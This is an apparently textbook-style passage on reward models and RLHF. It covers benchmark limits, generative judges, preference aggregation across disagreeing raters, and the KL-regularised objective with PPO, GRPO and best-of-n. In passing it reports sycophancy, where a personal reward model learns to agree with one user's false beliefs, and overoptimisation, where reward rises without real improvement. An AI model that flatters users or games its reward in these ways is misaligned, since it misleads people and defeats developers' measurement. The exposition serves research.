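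Malik and colleagues also trained policies with PPO on 17 reward models, and the benchmark was much less informative for these. The poor reward models scored low, but all the decent ones, with scores from 49.8 to 68.5, produced similarly good policies. Some of the highest scorers produced bad policies. This happened when the reward model was built on Meta's Llama 3.1 Instruct and the policy on Tülu 3's SFT model, even though both were trained from the same pretrained Llama. They advise developers to apply a top reward model's training recipe to their own model instead of downloading the finished reward model.

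The most direct evidence comes from human votes in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024). The study used each of nine reward models to choose training pairs for the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model, then trained it separately on each set with direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that learns from comparisons without a reinforcement learning step. Visitors to Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between anonymous models' responses, cast 12,190 votes on the nine resulting policies and three unmodified models. A reward model's accuracy on earlier Arena votes correlated with its policy's success at up to 0.77, while scores on the original RewardBench correlated negatively. One 7-billion-parameter reward model produced a clearly better policy than the 20-billion-parameter model from the same family, whose policy did no better than the Llama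 model before training. Nine reward models is a small sample, and using Arena votes for both the test and the outcome probably raised the correlation.

Results from 2026 are less encouraging. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, trained four small language models with each of 13 reward models. The correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the language model's improvement stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. They measured accuracy on the same prompts that they used for training, so a mismatch in prompts can't explain the weak correlation. Their "true" reward was the score of another reward model, but they found similar trends when a GPT model judged the policies instead. Benchmarks don't always predict even best-of-n results well. In *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests reward models on individual users' preferences, the best of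 three benchmarks had a rank correlation of only 0.26 with best-of-n results and 0.37 with PPO results.

One explanation is that accuracy measures only the order of the scores, while a policy learns from the size of the score differences between responses it is likely to write. For example, a reward model might score every explanation of the moon landing far above every list of exercises, and rank the explanations correctly but with almost identical scores. Its accuracy would be perfect, but a policy that already writes only explanations would get nearly the same reward for every response, so it would improve very slowly. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove a lower bound on training time that grows as the variance of these rewards shrinks. Cutting the variance a thousandfold raises the bound tenfold. The same reward model could work well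 for a weaker policy that still writes lists, so no single ranking of reward models is right for every policy.

Accuracy also treats all errors as equally bad, but Shang and colleagues prove for a simplified policy that some errors help training. In one simulation, the best response had a true reward of 1, a mediocre one had 0.8 and the rest had −1. When the mediocre response was much more common at the start, training on the true rewards made it even more common and then stalled for a long time. When the researchers wrongly scored it −1, the policy moved straight to the best response. They used this result to design a version of accuracy that doesn't penalize mistakes about responses scoring below the policy's average. It usually predicted improvement better than plain accuracy, but its correlations were also below 0.4.

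A benchmark is therefore useful for ruling out poor reward models and often for choosing one for best-of-n sampling. Developers choosing a reward model for reinforcement learning still have to try the candidates on their own policy.

### Reward models that write out a judgement

A reward model with a single output gives no reasons for its scores. A *generative reward model* is a language model that typically reads a prompt and two responses, writes a judgement and ends with a verdict, A or B. Writing the judgement lets the model check a fact or work through a calculation, but it is slow. In *CAMEL*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026) report that one 32-billion-parameter model writes about 900 tokens per comparison on RewardBench.

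CAMEL, which has 14 billion parameters, first gives a one-token verdict, A or B, and the probabilities it assigns to the two tokens measure its confidence. If one is at least about 150 times as probable as the other, CAMEL stops there. Otherwise it writes a short reflection and gives a second verdict, which may differ from the first. Zhu and colleagues trained it with reinforcement learning, using a reward of +1 for a correct final verdict and −1 for a wrong one. They used every comparison twice, once with the first verdict forced to A and once with it forced to B, so that half of the first verdicts were wrong and the model had to learn to overturn them.

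| Reward model | RewardBench | RM-Bench | JudgeBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAMEL, one-token verdict only | 90.5% | 74.8% | 65.2% | 76.8% |
| CAMEL, reflecting when unsure | 92.4% | 81.9% | 69.1% | 81.1% |
| CAMEL, always reflecting | 92.8% | 84.2% | 71.6% | 82.9% |
| Best earlier model (single score, 70 billion parameters) | 95.1% | 73.8% | 70.2% | 79.7% |

The paper's headline figure of 82.9% comes from the version that always reflects, which gets none of the savings from stopping early. Reflection helps most on RM-Bench, where the one-token verdicts are often wrong, and adds little on RewardBench. Zhu and colleagues call the forced opening verdicts crucial, but their own results don't support this, since a version trained without them averaged 82.7% when it always reflected.

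These figures are all benchmark accuracies, which don't reliably predict training results for generative reward models either. In *R-Align*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared two such models, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, that scored within a point of each other on three benchmarks. They used each one to train the same 8-billion-parameter policy. The reward rose steadily in both runs, but the policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving on tests of its actual abilities, while the one trained with RRM-32B collapsed.

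The researchers looked for the cause in the written judgements. In one example, a user says that a presentation went terribly, and the better response is sympathetic while the other is clinical. A generative reward model picks the sympathetic response because it has bullet points. The verdict is right, but a policy trained on such verdicts could learn to write bullet points instead of showing sympathy. On one benchmark, 59% of RRM-32B's correct verdicts came with reasons that didn't match a reference explanation, compared with 40% for Qwen3-14B.

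Rewarding a model only for correct verdicts can make this worse. When Lai and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B this way, its accuracy on the same benchmark rose from 74.1% to 75.5%, but the share of correct verdicts with unsound reasons also rose, from 40.0% to 46.9%. Their method, R-Align, gives a reward only if the verdict is correct and another language model classifies the reasons as matching the reference. It reached 76.3% accuracy and lowered the share of correct verdicts with unsound reasons to 29.2%. The policy trained with the R-Align model averaged 61.7 across eight tests, compared with 59.4 when trained with the verdict-only model and 53.9 before training.

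Across the reward models in the study, accuracy alone had a correlation of 0.22 to 0.38 with the policy's results. Counting only verdicts with sound reasons raised the correlation to between 0.92 and 0.96. The difference is large, but it comes from a handful of reward models, some of which the researchers had trained to do well on the new measure. Gemini 3 Pro also both wrote the reference explanations and decided whether the reasons matched them. Lai and colleagues acknowledge that a preference can have more than one good reason. A written reason also isn't necessarily what produced the verdict.

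### Where the assumptions fail

The Bradley–Terry model treats raters' errors as random noise of the same size for every response and every rater. The exact shape of the noise matters little, since a normal distribution gives almost the same probabilities. Assuming equal noise is a bigger problem, because some raters are more reliable than others, as Stiennon and colleagues found, and a score that doesn't depend on the rater can't represent that difference.

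The scores also don't separate how serious an error is from how easy it is to notice. Suppose two answers about the moon landing differ only in that one falsely claims the astronauts stayed for a month. If 46% of raters notice the error and choose the accurate answer, and the rest choose at random, the accurate answer wins 73% of the time and scores 1 point higher. A slightly friendlier tone that 73% of raters prefer would raise the score by the same amount. The reward model would therefore value correcting the error and making the tone friendlier equally, even though everyone who noticed the error objected to it.

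Comparisons also leave out how good either response is. The reward scores of two excellent answers can differ by 1, and so can those of two useless ones. InstructGPT's raters did give each response a mark out of seven, but the reward model's loss used only the rankings. A developer therefore can't safely set a rule such as "show the user only responses that score above 2", since a score of 2 may mean different things for different prompts. One remedy would be to have raters also compare responses with a fixed reply, such as an admission that the model doesn't know. The fixed reply's score would be the reference point for that prompt, and any response that scored lower would be worse than no answer.

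Giving each response a single score implies that preferences are transitive, so that if A beats B and B beats C, A also beats C. The Bradley–Terry model also determines how often A beats C. If A beats B 73% of the time and B beats C 73% of the time, each pair's scores differ by about 1, so A's score is about 2 higher than C's and A must beat C 88% of the time. InstructGPT's data can't show whether an individual rater's preferences are transitive, because a rater who has to put responses in order can't record a cycle. A generative reward model that compares pairs could pick A over B, B over C and C over A.

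Raters who are each consistent can still produce a cycle as a group if their tastes conflict. Suppose three raters compare an accurate answer, a simple one, and an entertaining one. The first rater ranks them in that order, the second ranks them simple, entertaining, accurate, and the third ranks them entertaining, accurate, simple. Two of the three raters prefer the accurate answer to the simple one, two prefer the simple answer to the entertaining one, and two prefer the entertaining answer to the accurate one. The Bradley–Terry model fits these preferences best by giving all three answers the same score, so it predicts a 50% chance of either answer winning in every pair, although every pair has a two-to-one majority.

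## Combining the judgements of people who disagree

When people disagree, a reward model can favour the response that is worse on average, even when there are only two responses. Suppose 60% of people prefer response A by 1 unit of value, 40% prefer response B by 5 units, and everyone picks their favourite. A wins 60% of the comparisons, so the reward model scores A higher than B by log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. But B is better on average by 0.4 × 5 − 0.6 × 1 = 1.4 units. The comparisons don't show this because they record only which response each person preferred, not how strongly.

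Reinforcement learning then exaggerates the majority's lead. If the reference model writes A and B equally often and the penalty coefficient β is 0.1, the policy that best balances reward against penalty writes A 98% of the time. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) calls this kind of narrowing "preference collapse".

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) describes a hypothetical company that trains a college admissions chatbot on customer feedback, including on whether customers want to read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Most customers have high incomes and prefer other content, so the chatbot learns to mention the grant less. The majority gains slightly, while poorer students may never find out how to pay for college.

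### What the scores measure

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that a reward model trained on pooled comparisons ranks responses by their *Borda count*, a voting rule named after the 18th-century mathematician Jean-Charles de Borda. A response's Borda count is its average chance of beating the other responses to the same prompt:

$$\mathrm{Borda}(a) = \text{average over } b \text{ of } P(a \text{ preferred to } b)$$

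The proof starts at the best fit, where training's upward and downward pushes on each response's score cancel. Each response's predicted average win rate therefore equals its actual one. A higher score always gives a higher predicted win rate, so the scores rank the responses in the same order as their Borda counts.

The theorem assumes unlimited data, comparisons spread evenly over all pairs, and a reward model that can give each response any score. Real reward models have less freedom, since one network has to fit every prompt at once. Halpern and colleagues give a proof that if the score has to be a weighted sum of fixed features, training can rank one response below another even when every rater prefers the first.

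With two responses, the Borda count is a majority vote. With more, it depends on which other responses the raters saw. Suppose the data also include a clumsy rewrite of B that everyone likes slightly less than the original. A beats both versions of B 60% of the time, so its Borda count is 0.6. B beats A 40% of the time and the rewrite every time, so its Borda count is the average, 0.7. B now scores higher, although nobody has changed their mind about A and B. A clumsy rewrite of A would have widened A's lead instead.

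Language models produce many near-duplicate responses, so this matters in practice. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that gives less weight to responses with many close neighbours, but someone still has to decide what counts as close.

A response's Borda count can also be interpreted as its average percentile across people's individual rankings of the responses. A student's favourite answer ranks first whether it saves them a minute or pays for their degree, so the average doesn't reflect how strongly people prefer a response. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that this can be an advantage, because catering to whoever has the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

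Borda counts and average values give the same order if people's disagreements have the same random spread for every response. The grant example doesn't meet this condition because opinions vary much more about the answer that mentions the grant. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no deterministic method can always recover the order of average values from anonymous comparisons, however many there are.

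### How much value pooling can lose

The opening example assumed that everyone always picks their favourite. If people choose with Bradley–Terry noise instead, the strength of their preferences affects the data, because people who care less choose less consistently. The 60% would pick A only 73% of the time, while the 40% would pick B more than 99% of the time. B would win 56% of all comparisons and lead by 0.24 points. This correctly ranks B above A, but the lead is far short of 1.4. Making the minority care ten times as much would hardly increase it, since they already choose B almost every time.

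Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure the resulting loss. They define a method's *distortion* as the best achievable average value divided by the average value of the policy the method produces, taken for the possible population where this ratio is largest. A distortion of 2 means some population gets half the average value it could have had.

Their theorems assume that each person gives every response a value between 0 and 1 and chooses between responses using those values, with Bradley–Terry noise. A number $k$ sets how consistent people are. Someone who values one response at 1 and the other at 0 picks the first with probability $\sigma(k)$. The theorems also assume unlimited comparisons and treat each prompt separately.

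If each person makes one comparison, every method has a distortion of at least about $k/2$. For $k = 5$ the bound is about 2.5, so with any method, some population would get at most about 40% of the achievable value. RLHF without a KL penalty has a distortion of at least about $k$ when $k$ is large. When the policy has to stay close to a reference model, RLHF's distortion can grow exponentially with $k$.

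*Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, a later paper by Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, traces the exponential result to a mismatch between the responses that people compared and the responses that the reference model generates. Without that mismatch, and with limits on extreme rewards, RLHF's distortion is within a constant factor of the best possible. Haghtalab is an author of both papers.

This gives developers another reason to collect comparisons of their own model's responses. However, all these bounds describe worst cases, so we can't infer from them how much value a typical chatbot's users lose, which depends on how much real people disagree.

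### Whose preferences the data capture

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) contains conversations between language models and 1,500 participants, including samples matched to the British and American censuses. Participants chose their own topics, though the study encouraged them to raise personal values and controversies in some conversations. Up to four models answered each opening message, and participants rated the answers on a sliding scale.

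Rankings of the 21 models depended on who did the rating. Compared with the overall ranking, Google's PaLM 2 fell four places among people in the US, and a small Mistral model rose seven places in Africa. Some of this variation is probably noise, since random samples of 100 people also produced quite different rankings. The evidence is stronger that no model came close to pleasing everyone. In the US sample, even the most popular model won only 45% of the time when it appeared alongside up to three others.

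Kirk and colleagues also simulated a small group choosing one model for everyone. When the group was 100 white Americans rather than a representative 100, the US population did no worse on average, but non-white participants did worse. An average can therefore hide worse results for a minority. PRISM's own coverage is limited, because everyone in it was an English-speaking online worker, and the sample leans white, Western and educated.

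A much larger study, *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026), had 23,404 people in just two countries, the US and UK, talk to two models side by side for at least three turns. Preferences differed most by age. A model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Mistral's Magistral Medium came second among British adults under 35 and tenth among those aged 55 and over. Gemini 2.5 Pro still ranked first overall, and many of the lower-ranked models were too close to separate, so a shift of several places can reflect a small difference in preference.

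Disagreement also depends on the task. In *Creativity Benchmark* (2025), which covers marketing ideas, Australian and British respondents tended to favour DeepSeek Chat and Americans favoured OpenAI's o3, but the differences were modest. Age and gender made no significant difference to the rankings.

All these studies can only detect preferences between the responses people saw. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of someone who writes that they are struggling with a loss. Some people would want a reply that draws on their faith, and others a secular one. If the model only ever writes secular replies, no number of comparisons will reveal the difference.

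Zhang and colleagues asked 15,000 people in the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India to choose among responses written to express contrasting values. People's choices varied widely within every country, while 21 language models answering in English clustered around secular values and self-expression. The models' range covered only 41% of the participants. This probably overstates the gap, because each person's position came from about 14 choices, so chance alone would scatter people more than models. The main analysis also left out every case where someone preferred an ordinary Llama response.

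The proposed fix is to ask a model to write four responses "that represent diverse values" instead of sampling four separately. This raised the chance of getting at least one response with traditional values from 15% to 60%. Zhang and colleagues used this approach to collect Community Alignment, a public set of 233,319 comparisons from the same five countries. More than 2,500 of its prompts have judgements from at least ten people each, so researchers can study disagreement directly.

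### Several scores instead of one

One remedy is to sort raters into groups, by demographics or by their pattern of choices, and train a reward model for each. Developers can then match users to a model or alternate between models. In the opening example these options differ a great deal. The table counts value as the gain over each person's less preferred response:

| What people receive | Average value |
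|---|---|
| A for everyone | 0.6 |
| B for everyone | 2.0 |
| A 60% of the time and B 40%, at random | 1.16 |
| Each person's favourite | 2.6 |

Random alternation accurately reflects the split in opinion and keeps responses varied, but it does worse than giving everyone B. Matching does best and doesn't require comparing how strongly different people feel. However, developers must find out which group each user belongs to, and each reward model has less training data. Halpern and colleagues mention a third option, showing the user several responses and letting them choose, but this takes more of the user's time.

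A reward model can also output a range of scores for each response. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained such models to estimate an average and a spread, or the probability of each of several score levels. A wide spread suggests that something missing from the data, such as the rater's identity, affects the judgement.

They tested the idea on Anthropic's comparisons, mixing those about helpfulness with those about harm and removing the labels that distinguished them. An ordinary reward model scored the harmful response higher on 25% of prompts designed to defeat a chatbot's safeguards. Ranking responses by the low end of their estimated range cut this to 13%, while accuracy on helpfulness fell only from 68% to 66%. These figures describe the reward models' scores, not the behaviour of a trained chatbot. The same method could also penalise the answer about the Pell Grant, because people disagree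 about it and anonymous comparisons don't show whose concerns are justified.

Personal reward models treat each user as a group of one. Few users give enough feedback to train a model from scratch, so most methods learn a handful of shared components, such as a liking for brevity or for warmth, and estimate how much weight each user gives them from a few choices. These estimates take little storage but can only represent tastes that the shared components cover.

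### Voting rules and response times

Borda is one of many voting rules. *Nash learning from human feedback* replaces the single score with a search for the policy that has the highest worst-case win rate against any other policy. In practice, the policy trains against versions of itself. For the three raters whose preferences formed a cycle, the resulting policy gives the accurate, simple and entertaining answers a third of the time each. Gölz and colleagues prove that the distortion of Nash learning is about $k/2$, the lowest possible, with or without a limit on how far the policy can move from the reference model.

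That guarantee depends on the Bradley–Terry noise. If everyone always picks their favourite, as in the opening example, a model trained by Nash learning always outputs A, as a majority vote would. Nash learning handles cyclic preferences well, but it can't recover strength of preference from choices that don't show it.

Recording which rater made each comparison would help. Halpern and colleagues describe results showing that two comparisons from each person, instead of one, can be enough to work out the mix of preferences in a population, under some conditions on its structure. Most raters already make far more than two, so developers would mainly need to keep these records. They could then also pursue goals other than the highest average. For example, one response might be worth 2 to everybody, and another worth 3 to half the people and 1 to the rest. The averages are equal, but a developer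 who cares about fairness would choose the first.

Response time may reveal strength of preference without any extra questions. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) uses a standard model from psychology in which evidence builds up randomly until it reaches a boundary and the person chooses. People with stronger preferences tend to choose sooner. In the opening example, the people who prefer B by 5 units would take less than half as long, on average, as those who prefer A by 1. Echenique and colleagues weight each choice by its response time and prove that the weighted average approaches the population's true average preference, even if each anonymous rater chooses only once.

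The proof assumes that all raters need the same amount of evidence before they decide, because otherwise a cautious rater would look like an indifferent one. The method worked on simulated data and on data from an existing experiment about choices over time, but neither involved reading two long answers. In chatbot comparisons, reading speed and answer length could easily obscure the signal from response times. Standard preference datasets don't record response times, so nobody can check this on them yet.

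### One shared standard or many personal ones

Supporters of a shared standard can point out that people outside the company can inspect it. OpenAI makes this argument for its Model Spec, the public document that describes how its models should behave. OpenAI also asked more than 1,000 people worldwide for their views, but kept the final decision on what to change. It adopted some of the resulting proposals, postponed others and rejected some on principle or because they weren't feasible.

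A shared standard still has to combine conflicting views. In *CoVal*, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) asked about 1,000 people in 19 countries to rate and write criteria for good answers to contested questions. For a question about the economics of polygyny in rural Senegal, one criterion was to include relevant Islamic context, and another was to leave out religious commentary unless the user wanted it. The researchers also made a short version with up to four compatible criteria per question, which left out both of these. They acknowledge that the short version often reflects the dominant views among participants. Recruitment can also skew the result. Some teams that OpenAI funded to test public consultation found that people recruited online were more optimistic about AI.

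Personalisation avoids much of this bargaining. If the most popular model in PRISM wins less than half the time, a single style will disappoint many people, often over things like tone, which affect nobody else. With personalisation, the grieving user who wants a religious reply can have one without imposing it on others.

Personalisation becomes a problem when a preference concerns what is true. Suppose a user believes that the moon landing was faked and consistently picks answers that agree. Other raters outvote this user in pooled data, but a personal reward model would learn to score those answers highly, which is sycophancy tailored to one person. Halpern and colleagues warn that personalisation could narrow the information people see and reinforce what they already believe, though they don't estimate how large the effect is. They also cite calls to limit personalisation. Kirk and colleagues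 add that people's preferences can work against their own interests, as when they want a chatbot to seem human despite evidence of harm.

A natural compromise is to personalise tone, length and format while keeping common rules for facts and safety. People still dispute the boundary between the two. Grieving readers, for example, can disagree about whether a promise that their faith will bring them strength is a matter of tone or a claim about the world.

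## Improving the model by reinforcement learning

Most methods of training a policy on a reward model's scores pursue the same objective, the average reward minus the KL penalty. Written out in full, it is:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta \, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right]$$

The second average is the KL divergence. If the policy is twice as likely as the reference model to write a response, that response contributes log 2, or 0.69 nats, to the average.

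Without the reward term, training would change nothing, because the reference model would already be the best policy. If the reward were the only term, the best policy would always write the highest-scoring response, even if the reward model had scored it highly by mistake.

Ziegler and colleagues gave three reasons for the penalty. It keeps the policy's responses varied, and it keeps them similar to the ones the reward model learned from, where its scores are most reliable. The penalty also defined part of the task in their story-continuation experiments, where raters judged only style and the researchers relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic.

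### The best possible policy

The policy that maximises this objective has an exact formula. Multiply each response's reference probability by $e^{r/\beta}$, then divide by the total so that the probabilities add up to 1:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_{y} \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

To see why, take logarithms and solve for the reward:

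$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

Putting this into the objective cancels the reference probabilities and leaves

$$J(\pi) = \beta \log Z(x) - \beta \, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

The first term doesn't depend on the policy. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are the same, so $J$ is largest when $\pi = \pi^*$.

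Suppose the reference model can give only three answers to the moon-landing prompt: the technical one, the friendly one that wrongly mentions a month-long stay, and the short, correct one. Their rewards are 0, 1 and 2.

| | Technical (reward 0) | Friendly but wrong (reward 1) | Short and correct (reward 2) | Average reward | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.70 | 0 |
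| Optimum at β = 1 | 0.18 | 0.29 | 0.53 | 1.35 | 0.32 nats |
| Optimum at β = 0.25 | 0.001 | 0.03 | 0.97 | 1.97 | 1.47 nats |

With the weaker penalty, the policy gives the same answer almost every time. That is fine here because the reward model scores the answers correctly. If the reward model had swapped the scores of the last two answers, the policy would give the child the answer about the month-long stay 99% of the time at β = 0.25, compared with 68% at β = 1.

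Only the ratio $r/\beta$ matters, so doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β. A value of β is hard to interpret unless we also know the scale of the rewards. OpenAI chose 0.02 for InstructGPT by experiment. At that value, a reward advantage of one point would multiply a response's odds by $e^{50}$ at the optimum, but real training ends long before reaching the optimum. In OpenAI's experiments, human ratings of the responses were best when β was about 0.01 to 0.02 and poor when it was 0 or 2.

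Developers can't calculate the optimal policy directly, because $Z$ is a sum over every possible response. Zeng and colleagues note that the formula comes from economic models of choice, which also assume a known list of options. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses the formula in a way that cancels $Z$, while reinforcement learning moves towards the optimal policy by trial and error.

### One training step

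Suppose training at β = 1 has already moved the three probabilities from 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 to 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. The next step might go like this:

1. **Sample.** The policy writes four responses to the prompt. Two are the technical answer, one is the friendly answer and one is the short answer.
2. **Score.** The reward model gives them 0, 0, 1 and 2.
3. **Subtract the penalty.** The policy is now 1.5 times as likely as the reference model to write the short answer, so its reward falls by log 1.5, from 2 to 1.59. The technical answer has become less likely, so its reward rises from 0 to 0.22. The friendly answer's reward stays at 1.
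4. **Estimate the advantage.** A response's *advantage* is how much better it did than expected. A simple estimate subtracts the average reward of the other three responses. This gives 1.11 for the short answer, 0.32 for the friendly one and −0.72 for each technical one.
5. **Update.** Each response's advantage multiplies the gradient of its log-probability. The short and friendly answers become more likely, and the technical answer becomes less likely.

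Subtracting a baseline, such as the expected reward, from each reward makes the updates less noisy. If every reward were positive, a policy trained on the rewards alone would become more likely to write whatever it sampled, good or bad. These errors would cancel out over enough samples, but that could take a long time. Lambert shows that subtracting a baseline leaves the average update unchanged, provided that the baseline doesn't depend on the sampled response.

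The friendly answer's probability rises in this step, even though its optimal probability is slightly lower, at 0.29, because it scored higher than the other samples, two of which were technical answers. As the policy improves, the same answer will be compared with better samples. At the optimum, all three answers have the same reward after the penalty, 1.03, so every advantage is zero and training no longer changes the policy.

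A response's log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, so an update changes the probability of every token in the response. InstructGPT's run used about 256,000 responses in about 500 batches of 512, with about eight responses to each prompt over the whole run.

### PPO's clipping and value model

Generating responses is slow, so developers like to make several updates from each batch. After the first update, however, the policy is no longer the one that wrote the batch, and large updates based on old responses can ruin it. PPO deals with this by tracking how much each token's probability has changed since the policy wrote the batch. If $\rho$ is the new probability divided by the old one and $A$ is the advantage, PPO maximises

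$$\min\big(\rho A,\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\, A\big)$$

The clip function holds $\rho$ between $1-\varepsilon$ and $1+\varepsilon$. OpenAI set $\varepsilon$ to 0.2 for InstructGPT. Suppose a token had a probability of 0.10 when the policy wrote it. If its advantage is positive, the updates push the probability up until it reaches 0.12. If its advantage is negative, they push it down until it reaches 0.08. Because the objective takes the minimum, clipping applies only when the probability has already moved far enough in the right direction. If other updates have moved it the wrong way, PPO pushes it back without clipping.

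As *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) explains, clipping removes the incentive to move $\rho$ outside the range, but updates for other tokens can still move it there. Clipping also doesn't replace the KL penalty, which compares the policy with the reference model throughout the run. Because clipping compares the policy with its own recent version, ten batches in a row could still raise a token's probability sixfold.

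PPO also trains a *value model*, another language model that predicts the final reward from the text so far. Suppose it predicts 1.5 partway through the friendly answer and 0.4 just after the words "for a month". PPO can then give those tokens a negative advantage and give the rest of the answer higher advantages. The simpler estimate in the example above gives every token in a response the same advantage.

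This precision depends on how accurate the value model's predictions are, and it takes a lot of memory because PPO needs up to four models at once: the policy, the reference model, the reward model and the value model. For InstructGPT, OpenAI kept the value model as small as the reward model, even for its largest policy.

### Methods without a value model

Reinforcement learning can also work without a value model. The 1992 algorithm REINFORCE treats the whole response as one action and subtracts a simple baseline from its reward, such as the average of all rewards so far. *REINFORCE leave-one-out* samples several responses to each prompt and compares each response's reward with the average reward of the others, as in the worked step.

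Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced, also compares responses to the same prompt. It calculates each response's advantage by subtracting the whole group's average score from the response's score and dividing the result by the group's standard deviation. It usually keeps PPO's clipping. It normally applies the KL penalty as a separate term in the loss, so its advantages use the raw scores. Scores of 0, 0, 1 and 2 have an average of 0.75 and a standard deviation of 0.83, which gives advantages of −0.90, −0.90, 0.30 and 1.51.

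Dividing by the standard deviation can amplify noise in a reward model's scores. Scores of 1.00, 1.00, 1.01 and 1.02 give the same advantages as 0, 0, 1 and 2, although the differences in the first set are probably noise. With pass-or-fail rewards, the division can help the policy learn from a hard problem that only one response in the group solves. Lambert describes a variant, Dr. GRPO, that omits the division. Its advantages differ from leave-one-out's only by a constant factor, which is 4/3 for a group of four. The algorithms are therefore similar, and Lambert considers the data more important than the choice between them.

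Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024), in *Back to Basics*, compared several methods on Stiennon and colleagues' summarisation data and Anthropic's dialogue data. They used two open models with about 7 billion parameters each, Pythia and Llama. GPT-4 judged the results against the reference summaries or the replies that Anthropic's raters had preferred:

| Method | Summaries (Pythia) | Dialogue (Pythia) | Dialogue (Llama) |
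|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out, four responses per prompt | 77.9% | 43.7% | 64.1% |
| Leave-one-out, two responses per prompt | 74.2% | 47.6% | 62.2% |
| REINFORCE with an average-reward baseline | 70.7% | 37.9% | 55.3% |
| PPO | 67.6% | 29.2% | 32.0% |
| DPO | 66.6% | 39.0% | 61.9% |

Leave-one-out did best in every column, but its lead over PPO on Llama probably overstates the difference between the algorithms. The PPO model's replies there averaged only 16 tokens, compared with 61 for leave-one-out with four responses, which suggests that the PPO run went wrong. No people judged the results, and with 1,000 test prompts, gaps of three or four points in win rate could be chance.

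Ahmadian and colleagues tested PPO with parts of it removed or adjusted. They found that clipping took effect less than 5% of the time and that removing it did no harm. They also found that the more the advantage depended on the value model's predictions instead of the actual rewards, the lower the final reward was.

They argue that PPO was designed for systems that start from scratch, where updates are very noisy. A pretrained language model already gives most of its probability to a few sensible tokens, so its updates are steadier and PPO's extra components help less. This is good evidence that the value model is unnecessary when a response gets a single score at its end. Clipping would probably matter more if developers made many updates from each batch.

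### Best-of-n sampling

Best-of-n sampling is the simplest alternative because it does not train the policy further. It samples $n$ responses from the reference model and selects the one with the highest score from the reward model.

This selection also moves the distribution of responses away from the reference model, and we can calculate how far. Suppose a response scores higher than a fraction $u$ of the reference model's responses. It wins if the other $n-1$ samples all score lower, which happens with probability $u^{n-1}$. Since it could have been any of the $n$ samples, selection multiplies its probability by $n u^{n-1}$. Averaging the logarithm of this factor over the winning responses gives

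$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

This is exact if responses never tie and an upper bound if they do. For $n = 16$ it is 1.84 nats.

Best-of-n achieves a high reward for how far it moves the policy from the original model. In the moon-landing example, best-of-4 picks the short answer 59% of the time, the friendly one 35% and the technical one 6%. Its average reward is 1.53, at a KL divergence of 0.56 nats. The best possible policy at that divergence would average 1.55.

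The disadvantage of best-of-$n$ sampling is that it must generate and score $n$ responses every time someone uses the model. The KL divergence also grows very slowly with $n$. Ziegler and colleagues set a target of 8 nats in one of their reinforcement learning experiments, and best-of-$n$ would need about 8,100 samples per prompt to reach that. Best-of-$n$ is often the sensible choice for modest improvements, or for trying out a reward model before a long training run.

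Developers can also change the reward without retraining anything. In *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) subtract a multiple of a harm score from the reward. They use a small set of prompts to find the multiple that keeps average harm within a chosen limit. Among the methods they tested that don't change the model's weights, best-of-n gave the best results and came close to methods that fine-tune the model.

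Developers can avoid generating $n$ responses at every use by fine-tuning the policy on the highest-scoring responses. Ahmadian and colleagues tested one version of this method, RAFT. With four responses per prompt, it did slightly worse than leave-one-out in all three comparisons, and its reward fell much more when they added strong noise to the scores. RAFT learns only from the top response, so one mistakenly high score can determine the whole update, whereas leave-one-out uses all four responses.

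### What to watch during a run

The average reward can't show on its own whether a run is going well, because the policy is being trained to increase it. Developers need to watch several other measures, preferably on prompts that aren't used for training:

| Symptom | Likely meaning |
|---|---|
| The reward is flat and the KL divergence stays near zero | β is too high, the updates are too small, or the reward model scores all the responses about the same |
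| The KL divergence climbs but the reward doesn't | The updates are too large or too noisy, and the policy is drifting |
| The reward rises on training prompts only | The policy is fitting those particular prompts |
| PPO's clipping takes effect much more than 5% of the time | The updates are too large, or each batch is being used too many times |
| Responses steadily get longer or shorter | The reward model or the training loss favours a certain length |
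| Responses to the same prompt become almost identical | β is too low, and there is little variation left to learn from |
| The reward rises but people or a separate judge see no improvement | Overoptimisation |

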